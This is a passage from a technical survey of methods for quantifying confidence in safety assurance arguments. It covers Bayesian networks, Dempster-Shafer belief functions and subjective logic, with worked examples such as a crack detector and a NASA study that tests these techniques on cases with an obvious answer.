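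Gattani uses a Bayesian network to plan tests. The method allows for algorithms that fail some trials even when they work properly, as most learned models do. The network connects whether the algorithm works, how many trials succeed, and whether that number reaches a threshold. In one set of simulations, a working algorithm succeeds in 80 percent of trials and a faulty one in 22.5 percent. Requiring at least two successes in three trials would accept about 90 percent of working algorithms and 13 percent of faulty ones. Requiring at least five in nine would accept about 98 percent of working algorithms and 3 percent of faulty ones.

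A developer could use such figures to decide how many trials to pay for, but nine photographs of the same beam would not count as nine independent trials.

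## Separating ignorance from disbelief with belief functions

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. An assessor who gives a claim a confidence of 0.5 may have a hundred test results evenly split for and against the claim, or no evidence at all.

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster developed in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, lets an assessor leave part of their belief uncommitted. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) applies this idea to assurance cases. The uncommitted part should grow if nobody has assessed a component's security, and belief should increase as assessors rule out defeaters.

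### Mass, belief and plausibility

The assessor divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possibilities, and each set's share is its mass. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche give the example of a person judging whether an indicator light is on. The person assigns a mass of 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "on or off", and this last mass supports neither answer.

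Belief in a statement is the total mass of the sets that guarantee it, and plausibility is one minus the belief in its negation. Belief that the light is on is therefore 0.2, and its plausibility is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With more than two possibilities, the assessor can record partial knowledge. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a noisy sensor reading of a traffic signal might justify some mass on "red or yellow" without favouring either colour. If the assessor puts mass only on sets with one member, belief and plausibility are equal and the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

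For a claim that is either true or false, the assessor needs only a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncommitted share u, which add up to 1. Dempster's rule combines two independent sources of evidence about the same claim. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, discards the products in which the sources contradict each other, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again:

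conflict K = b1 × d2 + d1 × b2

combined belief = (b1 × b2 + b1 × u2 + u1 × b2) / (1 − K)

combined disbelief = (d1 × d2 + d1 × u2 + u1 × d2) / (1 − K)

Graydon and Holloway reproduce an example by Ayoub and colleagues in which testing and a fault tree analysis (a diagram of how failures could combine to cause a hazard) both support the claim that a hazard is rare enough.

| Source | Belief | Disbelief | Uncommitted |
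|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Testing | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both, by Dempster's rule | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

The conflict is 0.19. Combined belief is higher than either source gives alone, and the uncommitted share is much smaller.

### Opinions and test counts

In Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, the triple of belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u) is an opinion. The logic adds a base rate (a), the probability the assessor would assign to the claim without any evidence, which is often 0.5. The expected probability of the claim is b + a × u.

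An assessor can calculate an opinion directly from r passes and s failures:

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 controls how quickly uncertainty falls as results come in. With a base rate of 0.5, it has the same effect on the expected probability as adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure.

| Passes | Failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
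|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| 98 | 2 | 0.961 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.971 |

The top two rows show the two meanings of 0.5. The 0.961 in the bottom row is not the probability that the component meets its requirement, which depends on the pass rate the claim requires, as with the traffic cone detector. The uncertainty of 0.020 depends only on the number of tests, so it would be just as low if all hundred tests were unrepresentative.

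### The crack detector with an interval for S

Suppose that the 0.60 for S is mostly guesswork. The assessor has some evidence that experts do as well on images as at the structure and a little evidence that they don't, so they give S a belief of 0.40 and a disbelief of 0.20, and leave 0.40 uncommitted. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is still 0.60. A and B stay at 0.95 and 0.90 with nothing uncommitted. If the top claim is true exactly when all three parts are, and the evidence for each is independent, then:

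belief in the top claim = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.342

plausibility of the top claim = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

The midpoint is 0.513, the same value the cumulative rule gave. The width of the interval comes entirely from ignorance about S. If the 0.60 had come from a trial with forty inspectors, the assessor might have assigned a belief of 0.60 and a disbelief of 0.40, leaving nothing for ignorance. Both ends of the interval would then be 0.513.

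Later evidence can raise belief above the current plausibility. Suppose a successful site trial would, on its own, justify a belief of 0.90 in S with no disbelief. By Dempster's rule, belief in S rises to 0.93 and disbelief falls to 0.02. Belief in the top claim becomes 0.79 and its plausibility 0.83, because the trial removes most of the earlier disbelief as well as narrowing the gap between belief and plausibility.

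If the owner's pass mark is 0.50, an interval of 0.342 to 0.684 doesn't settle whether the detector passes. The interval reflects the evidence fairly, but an owner who has to decide before the trial needs a further rule, such as comparing only the belief, 0.342, with the pass mark.

### What a false premise proves

The plausibility of 0.684 assumes that the top claim is false if A, B or S is false. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a false subclaim usually leaves its parent unsupported instead. If so, disbelief in A, B or S only adds to the uncommitted share of the top claim. Belief in the top claim stays at 0.342, disbelief falls to zero and plausibility rises to 1.

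Neither assumption suits the crack detector. It is evidence against the top claim if the detector does worse than experts on the test images, or if experts do worse on images than at the structure. But if the test images don't resemble the images it processes in service, the detector might still work well enough. An assessor could therefore count disbelief in A and S against the claim but not disbelief in B, which gives a plausibility of 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

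Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, write such choices into the argument as logical rules. A direct rule states that the conclusion is true if the premise is, and a reverse rule states that the conclusion is false if the premise is. The assessor gives a belief to each rule. For a single premise:

belief in the conclusion = belief in the premise × belief in the direct rule

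disbelief in the conclusion = disbelief in the premise × belief in the reverse rule

Assigning full belief to the reverse rules for A and S, and none to the reverse rule for B, gives the plausibility of 0.76. An earlier paper, *Uncertainty Elicitation and Propagation in GSN Models of Assurance Cases*, argues that a formula for passing uncertainty up an argument needs this kind of logical reading to justify it, and that few belief-function methods provide one. Assessors then have more questions to answer, because when a conclusion has several premises, they have to judge the link from each premise as well as the link from all of them together.

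Cyra and Górski separate the premises from the warrant, which is the reason why the premises support the conclusion. Assessors rate each in words. They choose a decision from four levels, from "rejectable" (0) to "acceptable" (1), and their confidence in it from six levels, from "lack of confidence" (0) to "for sure" (1). As Graydon and Holloway explain, the method converts the two ratings by these formulas:

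belief = confidence × decision

plausibility = 1 − confidence × (1 − decision)

"With high confidence tolerable" stands for a confidence of 3/5 and a decision of 2/3. That gives a belief of 0.40 and a plausibility of 0.80, the same as for S. (The full method also rescales the ratings with functions fitted to the judgements of the 31 students.)

For a conclusion that needs all its premises, Cyra and Górski multiply the beliefs in the premises and the warrant. The plausibility is:

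1 − belief in the warrant × (1 − product of the premises' plausibilities)

If belief in the warrant is zero, the conclusion has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, which represents complete ignorance. A sideclaim such as S could reasonably serve as a warrant, in which case the plausibility of the top claim would be 1 − 0.40 × (1 − 0.855) = 0.942.

| What the assessor assumes about the parts | Belief | Plausibility |
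|---|---|---|
| Any false part refutes the top claim | 0.342 | 0.684 |
| A false A or S refutes it, and a false B only withdraws support | 0.342 | 0.76 |
| S is a warrant, and a false A or B refutes the claim if S holds | 0.342 | 0.942 |
| Any false part only withdraws support | 0.342 | 1 |

Disbelief in S is 0.20 in every row, but a reader who saw only a plausibility of 0.942 might conclude that there was hardly any evidence against the detector. Belief is safer than plausibility to compare between cases, unless the cases also state what a false premise implies.

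### Other rules for argument steps

Ayoub and colleagues use Dempster's rule when several pieces of evidence support one claim. When subclaims cover different parts of a claim, they use a weighted average, computed separately for belief and disbelief. In their example, the belief that a hazard is under control is 0.80 for one hazard and 0.815 for the other, so with equal weights the belief that both are under control is about 0.807. As with the averages in Assurance 2.0, good results for many hazards can hide a bad result for one.

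Assessors who use this method must judge both how sufficient and how insufficient the evidence is. Ayoub and colleagues expect the second judgment to reduce confirmation bias. They report that their preliminary experience supports this, but they did not test it experimentally.

Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche set disbelief to zero because, they argue, the leaves of a safety case cannot be false. A confidence of 0.60 in S then leaves 0.40 uncommitted, whatever the reason for the doubt, and every claim has a plausibility of 1. The method uses the vocabulary of belief functions but no longer distinguishes ignorance from disbelief.

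They combine confidences with variants of the noisy gates used in Bayesian networks. Two independent lines of support at 0.75 and 0.50 give 0.875, the same result as multiplying the doubts. When all the premises are needed, each has a weight for its importance, and confidence in the conclusion cannot exceed the average of the weights. Awkwardly, a crucial premise with a weight of 1 and a minor one with a weight of 0.2 limit the conclusion to 0.60, even if nobody doubts either premise or the step itself.

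Later work from the same group in Toulouse restores the missing quantity. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety arguments and confidence quantification* describes a model with belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and separate rules for complementary and redundant premises. *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* takes its inputs from experts, who give a decision on each lowest-level claim and their confidence in that decision. *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* formalises the measures and the rules for passing them up a GSN argument.

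The inputs remain a weak point. *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* uses a survey of safety experts to estimate how much confidence the techniques in railway standards provide. Like the survey by Nair and colleagues, this one records only what experts believe. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* argues that the numbers used in this field are often a naive encoding of judgements that experts made in words, and proposes working without numbers.

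### Opinions throughout an argument

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (May 2026), Herd, Kelly, Sabsch and Gauerhof want a single scheme that covers a whole argument. They give an opinion to every goal, piece of evidence and assumption in a GSN diagram. They also give each link two opinions about the conclusion, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false. These have much the same role as the direct and reverse rules.

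If a conclusion needs all of its premises, the assessor combines them with subjective logic's version of "and". If any one premise is enough, the assessor uses its version of "or". For several sources about the same claim, the assessor uses cumulative fusion if the sources are independent and averaging fusion if they are not. The choice of fusion affects the uncertainty. If an author cites the same 98 passes and 2 failures twice, cumulative fusion counts them as 196 passes and 4 failures and halves the uncertainty to 0.010, while averaging fusion leaves it at 0.020.

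The example is a small argument, with three pieces of evidence, that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with two hazards. The claim about one hazard has two lines of support, one of which has no evidence yet. Either of two alternative measures would be enough for the other hazard. Every link gives a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if its premise is true, and full disbelief if its premise is false.

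| Opinions about the evidence (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) | Opinion about the top claim |
|---|---|
| Complete uncertainty about all three | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |
| Full belief in all three | 0.86, 0.00, 0.14 |
| (0.9, 0.0, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.74, 0.05, 0.21 |

The top row shows an advantage over a single probability. If the assessor knows nothing about the evidence, the calculation produces complete ignorance about the top claim instead of a number that looks like a finding. In the middle row, nobody doubts the evidence, so the 14 percent uncertainty comes entirely from the links.

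Herd, Sabsch and colleagues also handle assumptions explicitly. An assessor can keep a claim conditional ("the system is safe, given this assumption") and pass the condition up to the claims it supports, or combine the assumption with the claim once and mark it as used so that nobody discounts for it again. They test how much one assumption matters by recalculating confidence in the top claim with full belief, partial belief and full disbelief in the assumption. They label the last case "full uncertainty", even though the notation is meant to separate disbelief from uncertainty.

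Belief also means something different in this scheme than in Dempster-Shafer theory. Subjective logic's "and" multiplies the expected probabilities and moves some of the uncertainty into belief so that the combined opinion matches that product. The crack detector illustrates the difference when each part has a base rate of 0.5.

| Calculation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
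|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying beliefs and plausibilities | 0.342 | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.513 |
| Subjective logic's "and" | 0.489 | 0.316 | 0.195 | 0.513 |

Belief in the top claim is now 0.489, even though the claim can be true only if S is true and belief in S is only 0.40. The expected probability is unchanged, but an owner could no longer treat belief as the part of the case that evidence directly supports.

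The scheme needs two opinions for every link, so larger arguments take more work. Herd, Sabsch and colleagues largely leave the question of how to obtain these opinions to future research. They cite a study in which practitioners' main concern about quantitative methods was the extra effort, combined with poor guidance on how to apply the methods and interpret the results.

### Updating confidence while the system runs

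In the other paper from May 2026, on the traffic cone detector, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues attach safety performance indicators to claims in the argument. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines these indicators as metrics with thresholds, and crossing a threshold means the associated claim has failed. Lagging indicators, such as accident counts, record harm after it happens. The cone detector's indicator is a leading one, meant to warn earlier.

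A monitor uses the same counting formulas to turn each group of ten video frames into an opinion. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.833 and an uncertainty of 0.167. Cumulative fusion then adds this evidence to the existing opinion about the claim. If the group contains violations, a further operation moves belief in the claim into disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the group's opinion, and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

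Suppose the claim's initial opinion comes from 98 passes and 2 failures, and the next ten frames include two violations. The disbelief from those ten frames is 2/12, so one-sixth of the belief moves.

| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ten frames | 0.961 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| After adding the new counts | 0.946 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| After the penalty | 0.789 | 0.193 | 0.018 |

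Belief would need nearly 50 groups without a violation to return to its starting level. An ordinary Bayesian update would stop at the middle row. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately depart from it because they treat a lack of violations as only weak evidence.

The result is useful as an alarm, but it is no longer the probability of anything in particular. The penalty takes the same share of belief however long the good record is. If the detector had already run for a million frames, two bad ones would still move a sixth of the belief, and recovery would take far longer because there would be much more evidence to outweigh. The method also assumes that a violation is evidence against the claim. If the violation is instead a sign that conditions have changed, an assessor might prefer uncertainty to rise.

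Herd, Heinemann and colleagues ran the method on several simulated drives. In one, the detector missed cones, probably because other cones hid them, and belief fell at once and recovered slowly. In a drive without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. A short night drive left some uncertainty because it provided too few frames. These runs show that the rule behaves as designed, but not that its warnings come before accidents or are rare enough for operators to take seriously.

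The proposed uses include raising an alert when disbelief passes a limit and collecting new training data when confidence falls. An operator could avoid overreacting to brief drops by acting only when a drop persists, although this gives up some of the speed that the penalty was meant to provide. To account for aging evidence, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest letting uncertainty grow again if no new results arrive, but they have not worked out a formula.

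### When the sources contradict each other

In 1979, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example that has troubled users of Dempster's rule ever since. Two doctors examine the same patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The rule multiplies the doctors' values for each pair of diagnoses and discards the products where the diagnoses differ. Only the product for the tumour remains, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the rule scales it up to 1. The result is certainty that the patient has a brain tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

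Researchers have proposed many other rules. Ronald Yager's rule leaves the conflicting mass uncommitted. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule assigns it to the pair of diagnoses in dispute, so 0.9801 goes to "meningitis or concussion". Another rule averages the doctors' opinions.

| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Not assigned to one diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
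| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Dempster, with 1% of each opinion uncommitted | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the fault is in the inputs. The first doctor declares concussion impossible by giving it no mass, either directly or as part of a larger set, and the second doctor rules out meningitis in the same way. If both are completely reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if the doctors' figures are treated as likelihoods from independent evidence and the three diagnoses were equally probable beforehand. If each doctor admits a 1 percent chance that their whole opinion is worthless, belief in a tumour falls from certainty to 1.5 percent, as the last row of the table shows.

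This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it means the result can depend heavily on a small input. An assessor who enters zero for a possibility that seems remote, but not impossible, can get an absurd result. The only warning is the amount of conflict, which is 0.9999 in Zadeh's example.

For a claim that is only true or false, conflict produces less dramatic results, but the rules still disagree. Suppose test results give a belief of 0.90 in a safety claim and accident reports give a disbelief of 0.90, each with 0.10 uncommitted. Dempster's rule gives about 0.47 for belief, 0.47 for disbelief and 0.05 uncommitted. Yager's rule, which Cyra and Górski use for separate arguments that support the same conclusion, gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82. An assessor could defend either result, but neither explains why the accident reports contradict the tests, which a reviewer needs to know. If the method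 also reports the conflict of 0.81, the reviewer can at least see that there is a contradiction to investigate.

Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent, so it counts the evidence twice when two reports describe the same test. Alternative "cautious" rules avoid this because they leave evidence unchanged when it is combined with itself.

### Three assessments at once

Bloomfield and Rushby think that belief functions are plausible for judging evidence but poorly suited to judging the argument built on it. In their view, these methods try to determine in one calculation whether the reasoning is sound, whether counterevidence defeats it, and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would have resolved the accident reports in the example above before anyone calculated strength. Bloomfield and Rushby also take the number of competing combination rules as a sign that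 nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

The objection is strongest against methods that let favourable evidence outweigh counterevidence. Developers should investigate accident reports that contradict a safety claim, but a high overall belief could give them an excuse not to. The objection is weaker against the method of Idmessaoud and colleagues, who state the logic of each step before assigning numbers to it.

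A defender can also point out that belief functions don't require a particular order of work. Reviewers could resolve the defeaters, check that the argument is sound, and then use belief functions to measure its strength. Most of the disbelief would be gone by then, but the ignorance would remain, since a claim that rests on five tests can be sound and still have a large uncommitted share. Assurance 2.0 has several competing rules too, and they gave results from 0.55 to 0.997 for the same three subclaims.

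Belief functions may be most useful earlier, in exploratory calculations while a doubt such as the one about S is still open. An assessor who prefers the ordinary rules can get most of the benefit by running the cumulative calculation twice, with S at 0.40 and then at 0.80. That gives 0.342 and 0.684, the same interval as before, without using Dempster's rule or its alternatives.

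## Testing the methods on cases with an obvious answer

Two combination rules can give very different confidence figures for the same argument, and an assessor usually has no true figure to compare them with. But some changes to an argument should have an obvious effect. For example, confidence that a system is safe should fall sharply if engineers learn that one of its hazards is out of control. Graydon and Holloway used changes like this to test the techniques they could find in late 2015, and published the results in a NASA report in 2016 and a journal version in 2017.

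### Reproducing the original examples

The study covers 12 techniques from 15 papers. Five techniques use Bayesian networks, six use belief functions or related theories, and one uses a weighted average. The papers on most of the techniques present the result as an aid to deciding whether a system is safe enough to use. Apart from the student experiment and the survey described earlier, support for the techniques came mainly from worked examples with plausible results. Zeng, Lu and Zhong, for instance, concluded from one example that they had proved the advantages of Dempster-Shafer theory, without comparing it with anything else.

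The NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each example, then changed it slightly. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that a defender of the technique could not easily accuse them of misapplying it. Reproduction was often difficult. Denney, Pai and Habli had not published all their inputs, so Graydon and Holloway used trial and error to find values that gave results within about 0.9 percentage points of the published ones. Zeng and colleagues' equations contained typing errors. Cyra and Górski had not published the functions that rescale their ratings, but gave access to the software that contains them.

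The study found counterexamples for nine techniques but could not test the other three. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche gave no worked example, and Guo published a network without its probabilities. Hobbs and Lloyd gave enough numbers to reproduce part of their network, which concerns a product's safety manual, but Graydon and Holloway did not understand the network's claims well enough to say what a plausible answer would be.

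### One bad hazard among many

Ayoub and colleagues illustrate their technique with a system that has two hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended it to 21. Formal proofs show that the engineers have eliminated the first 20, while tests and a fault tree analysis show that the last is rare enough. Each claim has a sufficiency, which plays the part of belief, and an insufficiency, which plays the part of disbelief. The technique averages them with equal weights. If all the evidence is good, the sufficiency of the claim that the engineers have dealt with every identified hazard is:

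(20 × 0.800 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Suppose the engineers entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof does not show what they wanted. The sufficiency for that hazard drops to 0.05. Suppose instead that the proofs are all good but operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the limit allows. Using Dempster's rule to combine the records with the tests and the fault tree lowers the sufficiency for hazard 21 from 0.815 to 0.326.

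| Case | Sufficiency for the affected hazard | Sufficiency for the top claim | Uncertainty about the top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | – | 0.801 | 0.099 |
| Worthless proof for hazard 20 | 0.050 | 0.765 | 0.096 |
| Records contradict the claim about hazard 21 | 0.326 | 0.777 | 0.096 |

Ayoub and colleagues give no exact pass mark, but they reject one argument because its uncertainty is very high relative to its sufficiency. All three cases in the table would pass by that standard. An analyst who looked only at the result could approve a system with a hazard known to occur too often.

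Graydon and Holloway found that good evidence could mask missing or contrary evidence in six of the techniques. In Denney, Pai and Habli's example, safety depends on a pitot probe, which measures airspeed. If the probe fails more often than its limit allows, the most likely level of confidence in the top claim falls only from "high" to "medium", because the probe's reliability has about a quarter of the weight. In Zeng and colleagues' example, very low confidence in one of four safety requirements reduces the mass on "very high confidence" from 0.988 to 0.973.

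Duan and colleagues assess an airport X-ray scanner. Graydon and Holloway gave its software a nearly complete proof of correctness (belief of 0.95) and a failed test (disbelief of 0.95). Belief and disbelief in the software are then equal, at 0.49. Adding a fairly weak code inspection that finds no problem raises belief in the software to 0.51, and belief in the whole scanner's safety is 0.91. The 0.91 is less absurd than it looks, because the calculation treats a separate timer interlock as enough to prevent an overdose on its own. The result for the software is harder to defend, because a failed test needs an explanation, which another favourable report does not provide.

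Cyra and Górski's technique has nearly the opposite fault. It multiplies beliefs when an argument needs all its premises, so small doubts about many hazards combine into a large doubt about the system.

| What the assessor believes about 20 hazards | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| Certain that 19 are under control, almost no support for the other | Very low |
| Certain about 4, very high confidence in 13, high confidence in 3 | Very low |
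| Certain about 19, evidence against the other | None |
| Certain about 4, very high confidence in 1, high confidence in 15 | None |

A system whose hazards mostly carry ordinary doubts gets the same result as a system with a serious gap, so any pass mark that rejected the second would also reject the first.

### Redrawing the list of hazards

The number of hazards in an argument depends partly on how analysts divide up dangerous situations. One analyst might list "fire", while another lists a fire in each of ten compartments. Graydon and Holloway took the 21-hazard case with the worthless proof and merged the first 19 hazards into one. They report that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079, which would change the decision from acceptance to rejection, even though the system and the evidence stayed the same.

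The 0.079 is an arithmetic slip, because it comes from adding the scores of three hazards and dividing by 21. The formula of Ayoub and colleagues gives:

(0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

The uncertainty is then about 0.07, not the reported 0.868, so the argument would probably still pass. But a fall of 0.21 is still too much for a change of labels. The study's example for Yamamoto's technique, which averages ratings from −2 to 2, shows the same problem without the error. If one of ten hazards is rated −1 and everything else is rated 2, the top claim gets 1.85. Merging the nine well-controlled hazards lowers that to 1.25, which changes the nearest description from "strongly satisfied" to "satisfied".

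Giving every hazard equal weight causes the problem. If the merged hazard kept the combined weight of the 19 it replaced, the result would stay at 0.765. Graydon and Holloway consider this defence but point out that the papers use equal weights in every example with weighted hazards and don't explain how to choose others.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the scope example contrived. In their version, subclaims at 0.95 and 0.50 average 0.725. Replacing the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims, all at 0.95, raises the average to 0.909. They reply that a real argument divides naturally into parts, and that dividing it differently would change the confidence in those parts. Splitting a test campaign into ten, for example, produces ten weaker pieces of evidence.

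This is true of splitting evidence, but a list of hazards can be split without weakening any evidence if each compartment already has its own fire test. Their rule for separate conditions is a better answer than calling the example contrived. It weights each part by its share of the risk, so the ten parts would divide the original weight between them and the average would stay at 0.725.

The crack detector is open to the same manipulation. Suppose its owner splits A into ten subclaims about ten kinds of crack and gives each a confidence of 0.95. The plain average, including B and S, becomes:

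(10 × 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 12 ≈ 0.92

The figure was 0.82 before the argument was redrawn, and nobody has learned anything new about S since. Multiplying all 12 figures, by contrast, wrongly lowers the result from 0.513 to 0.32. To keep the product unchanged, the owner would have to give each of the ten subclaims about 0.995. An assessor who redraws an argument therefore has to estimate the new claims afresh, whichever rule they use.

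### A key premise that hardly matters

Zhao and colleagues convert each step of an assurance argument into the form described by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which separates the premises, the warrant that connects them to the conclusion, and any exceptions. They build a Bayesian network for each step from a standard pattern. In their example, the premise is that the engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, and the conclusion is that the system is safe. They give the premise 90 percent confidence, treat the warrant that a system without hazards is safe as certain, and include no exceptions. The network also has a variable for whether the premises are adequate, which depends on variables for whether the hazard list is complete and whether anyone could have obtained the missing information.

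Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list is complete.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

Someone who is almost sure that the list omits hazards should not be 86 percent confident that the system is safe. The figure is that high because of the probability table for adequate premises. An incomplete list counts as adequate if nobody could have obtained the missing information. If somebody could have, it still has an 80 percent chance of counting as adequate. The published results are consistent with a 20 percent chance that the information was obtainable, in which case an incomplete list can remove only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of the confidence. The inputs printed in the NASA study put that chance at 85 percent, which would reduce the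 confidence in the bottom row to about 75 percent, still much too high.

Zhao and colleagues called their table "very arbitrary" and said experts should discuss it. Better numbers would help, but the underlying idea is also doubtful. An unknown hazard can hurt people even if the engineers had no way of finding it, so an excuse for missing it should not count as support for safety.

Bloomfield and Rushby would make completeness a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it. Confidence in safety is then 89.9 percent when confidence in completeness is 99.9 percent, 76.5 percent when it is 85 percent, and 0.09 percent when it is 0.1 percent (which they misquote as 0.01 percent). Their rule is sensitive to the premise, but 0.09 percent is not a sensible probability that the system is safe, since a system with an overlooked hazard may never have an accident. It makes more sense as a lower limit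 on the confidence that this argument can justify.

Two other techniques also failed, each on a different example. A pattern from the SERENE project treats failure frequency and severity as separate variables, then combines them into a judgement of safety. Graydon and Holloway compared two systems with the same set of failure frequencies and the same set of severities, but in the first the most frequent failure is the mildest, and in the second it is the most severe. The second system carries about a million times the risk, yet the pattern gives both the same result. Calculating the risk of each failure before adding the risks together would solve this.

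Nair and colleagues' technique uses a questionnaire to assess a hazard log. Its questions include whether there are attendance records for the workshops and information on the competence of the staff. The calculation works as it should, but the question about competence is the wrong one, because two engineers could get full marks even if the information showed they were incompetent.

Graydon and Holloway found similar problems with other inputs. In three techniques, assessors rate a piece of evidence without saying which claim it supports, although a test report may be strong evidence for one claim and weak for another. Denney, Pai and Habli's network treats "context appropriate" as one weighted factor among several, so evidence from an entirely different system might still lead to acceptance. None of the papers identifies a source of weights and probabilities shown to be trustworthy.

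### Leaving the gap to the reviewers

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an argument like those in the masking examples would never reach the calculation in Assurance 2.0, because reviewers would already have rejected the subclaim at 0.05 and investigated the operating records for hazard 21.

This defends the procedure well, but not the formula. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. Their averaging rule with equal weights would give the same 0.765 for the case with the worthless proof. The reviewers find the gap without using the number, so any of the other techniques could get the same protection by adding the same review. Graydon and Holloway had already said that masking need not be fatal, as long as people who use the number don't rely on it alone.

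Most of the 12 techniques were meant to help someone judge whether an argument is good enough, but the number in Assurance 2.0 is only for comparing arguments that reviewers have already accepted. A more relevant test for this purpose would use a subclaim that is weak enough to cause concern but strong enough for reviewers to accept. For example, reviewers might accept the claims about all 21 hazards, with a confidence of 0.95 in 20 of the claims and 0.70 in the other.

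| Calculation | All 21 at 0.95 | One at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Product, assuming independence | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Sum of doubts | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest confidence | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numerical assessment to identify subclaims that are only weakly true, which a purely logical review cannot do. It will if someone reads the individual figures, but anyone who reads only the average for the top claim would miss the weak subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the product and the sum of doubts as extra warning signs, but these help little here because the product is low and the sum of doubts is zero with or without the weak subclaim. Printing the lowest confidence beside the result would show the problem.

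Another difficulty is that there is no minimum confidence for accepting a claim. Two teams could read the same evidence and both assign 0.70 to the hazard claim. One might accept it and report 0.94 for the top claim, while the other might reject it and report that the top claim has no support.

### Counting only the cases where every premise is true

Nešić and colleagues change the calculation itself. The probability of a conclusion is a sum over every combination of true and false premises. Assessors find it hard to estimate the terms in which a premise is false, and those terms can keep confidence high after a crucial premise has failed. The method therefore drops them and keeps only the term in which everything is true:

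belief in the conclusion ≥ P(conclusion given the rule and premises) × P(rule) × P(premise 1) × … × P(premise n)

The rule might be that a system is acceptably safe if its engineers have identified and dealt with every significant hazard. The first factor is 1 if the argument has the premises that the rule requires, and close to 0 if one is missing or contradicted by the evidence. Multiplying the premises' probabilities assumes that the premises are independent given the evidence. Nešić and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that most published safety arguments make it too. They calculate the result in a Bayesian network, where the conclusion has a probability of zero whenever a premise or the rule is false.

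They tested the method on variants of one safety case adapted from the NASA study. The case starts with two hazards. They assigned a belief of 0.90 to the inference from a review, 0.95 to the inference from testing, 0.99 to the inference from formal verification, and 0.99 to each of four claims about tools and staff. They chose these values so that the product, 0.81, would be close to the figure in the NASA study. They then added 18 hazards, each with formal verification.

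| Case | Lower bound on belief in safety |
|---|---|
| 2 hazards, good evidence | 0.81 |
| 2 hazards, evidence for one missing | 0.08 |
| 20 hazards, good evidence | 0.56 |
| 20 hazards, evidence for one missing | 0.057 |
| 20 hazards, evidence against one | 0.057 |
| 20 hazards, very low confidence in the hazard list | 0.063 |
| 20 hazards, small doubts about most | 0.60 |
| 20 hazards, larger doubts about most | 0.19 |

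The method passes the masking tests, since one gap cuts the bound by about nine-tenths. A doubtful hazard list has a similar effect, and ordinary doubts no longer give a result like that of a missing proof. The values in the last two rows seem slightly too high, since the printed inputs give about 0.54 and 0.17. The case with small doubts cannot have a higher bound than the 20-hazard case with good evidence, because its inputs are weaker overall.

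The method succeeds largely because of its inputs. Nešić and colleagues entered 0.1 by hand wherever evidence was missing or contrary, and multiplication carried that reduction up to the top claim. Any product rule would do the same, including the one that Assurance 2.0 has largely abandoned. Nešić and colleagues also interpreted "very high" confidence as 0.99 and "high" as 0.90, whereas Cyra and Górski's scale starts from 0.80 and 0.60. The method avoids Cyra and Górski's fault mainly because it starts with smaller doubts. With their lower values, the case with small doubts would have a bound of about 0.02.

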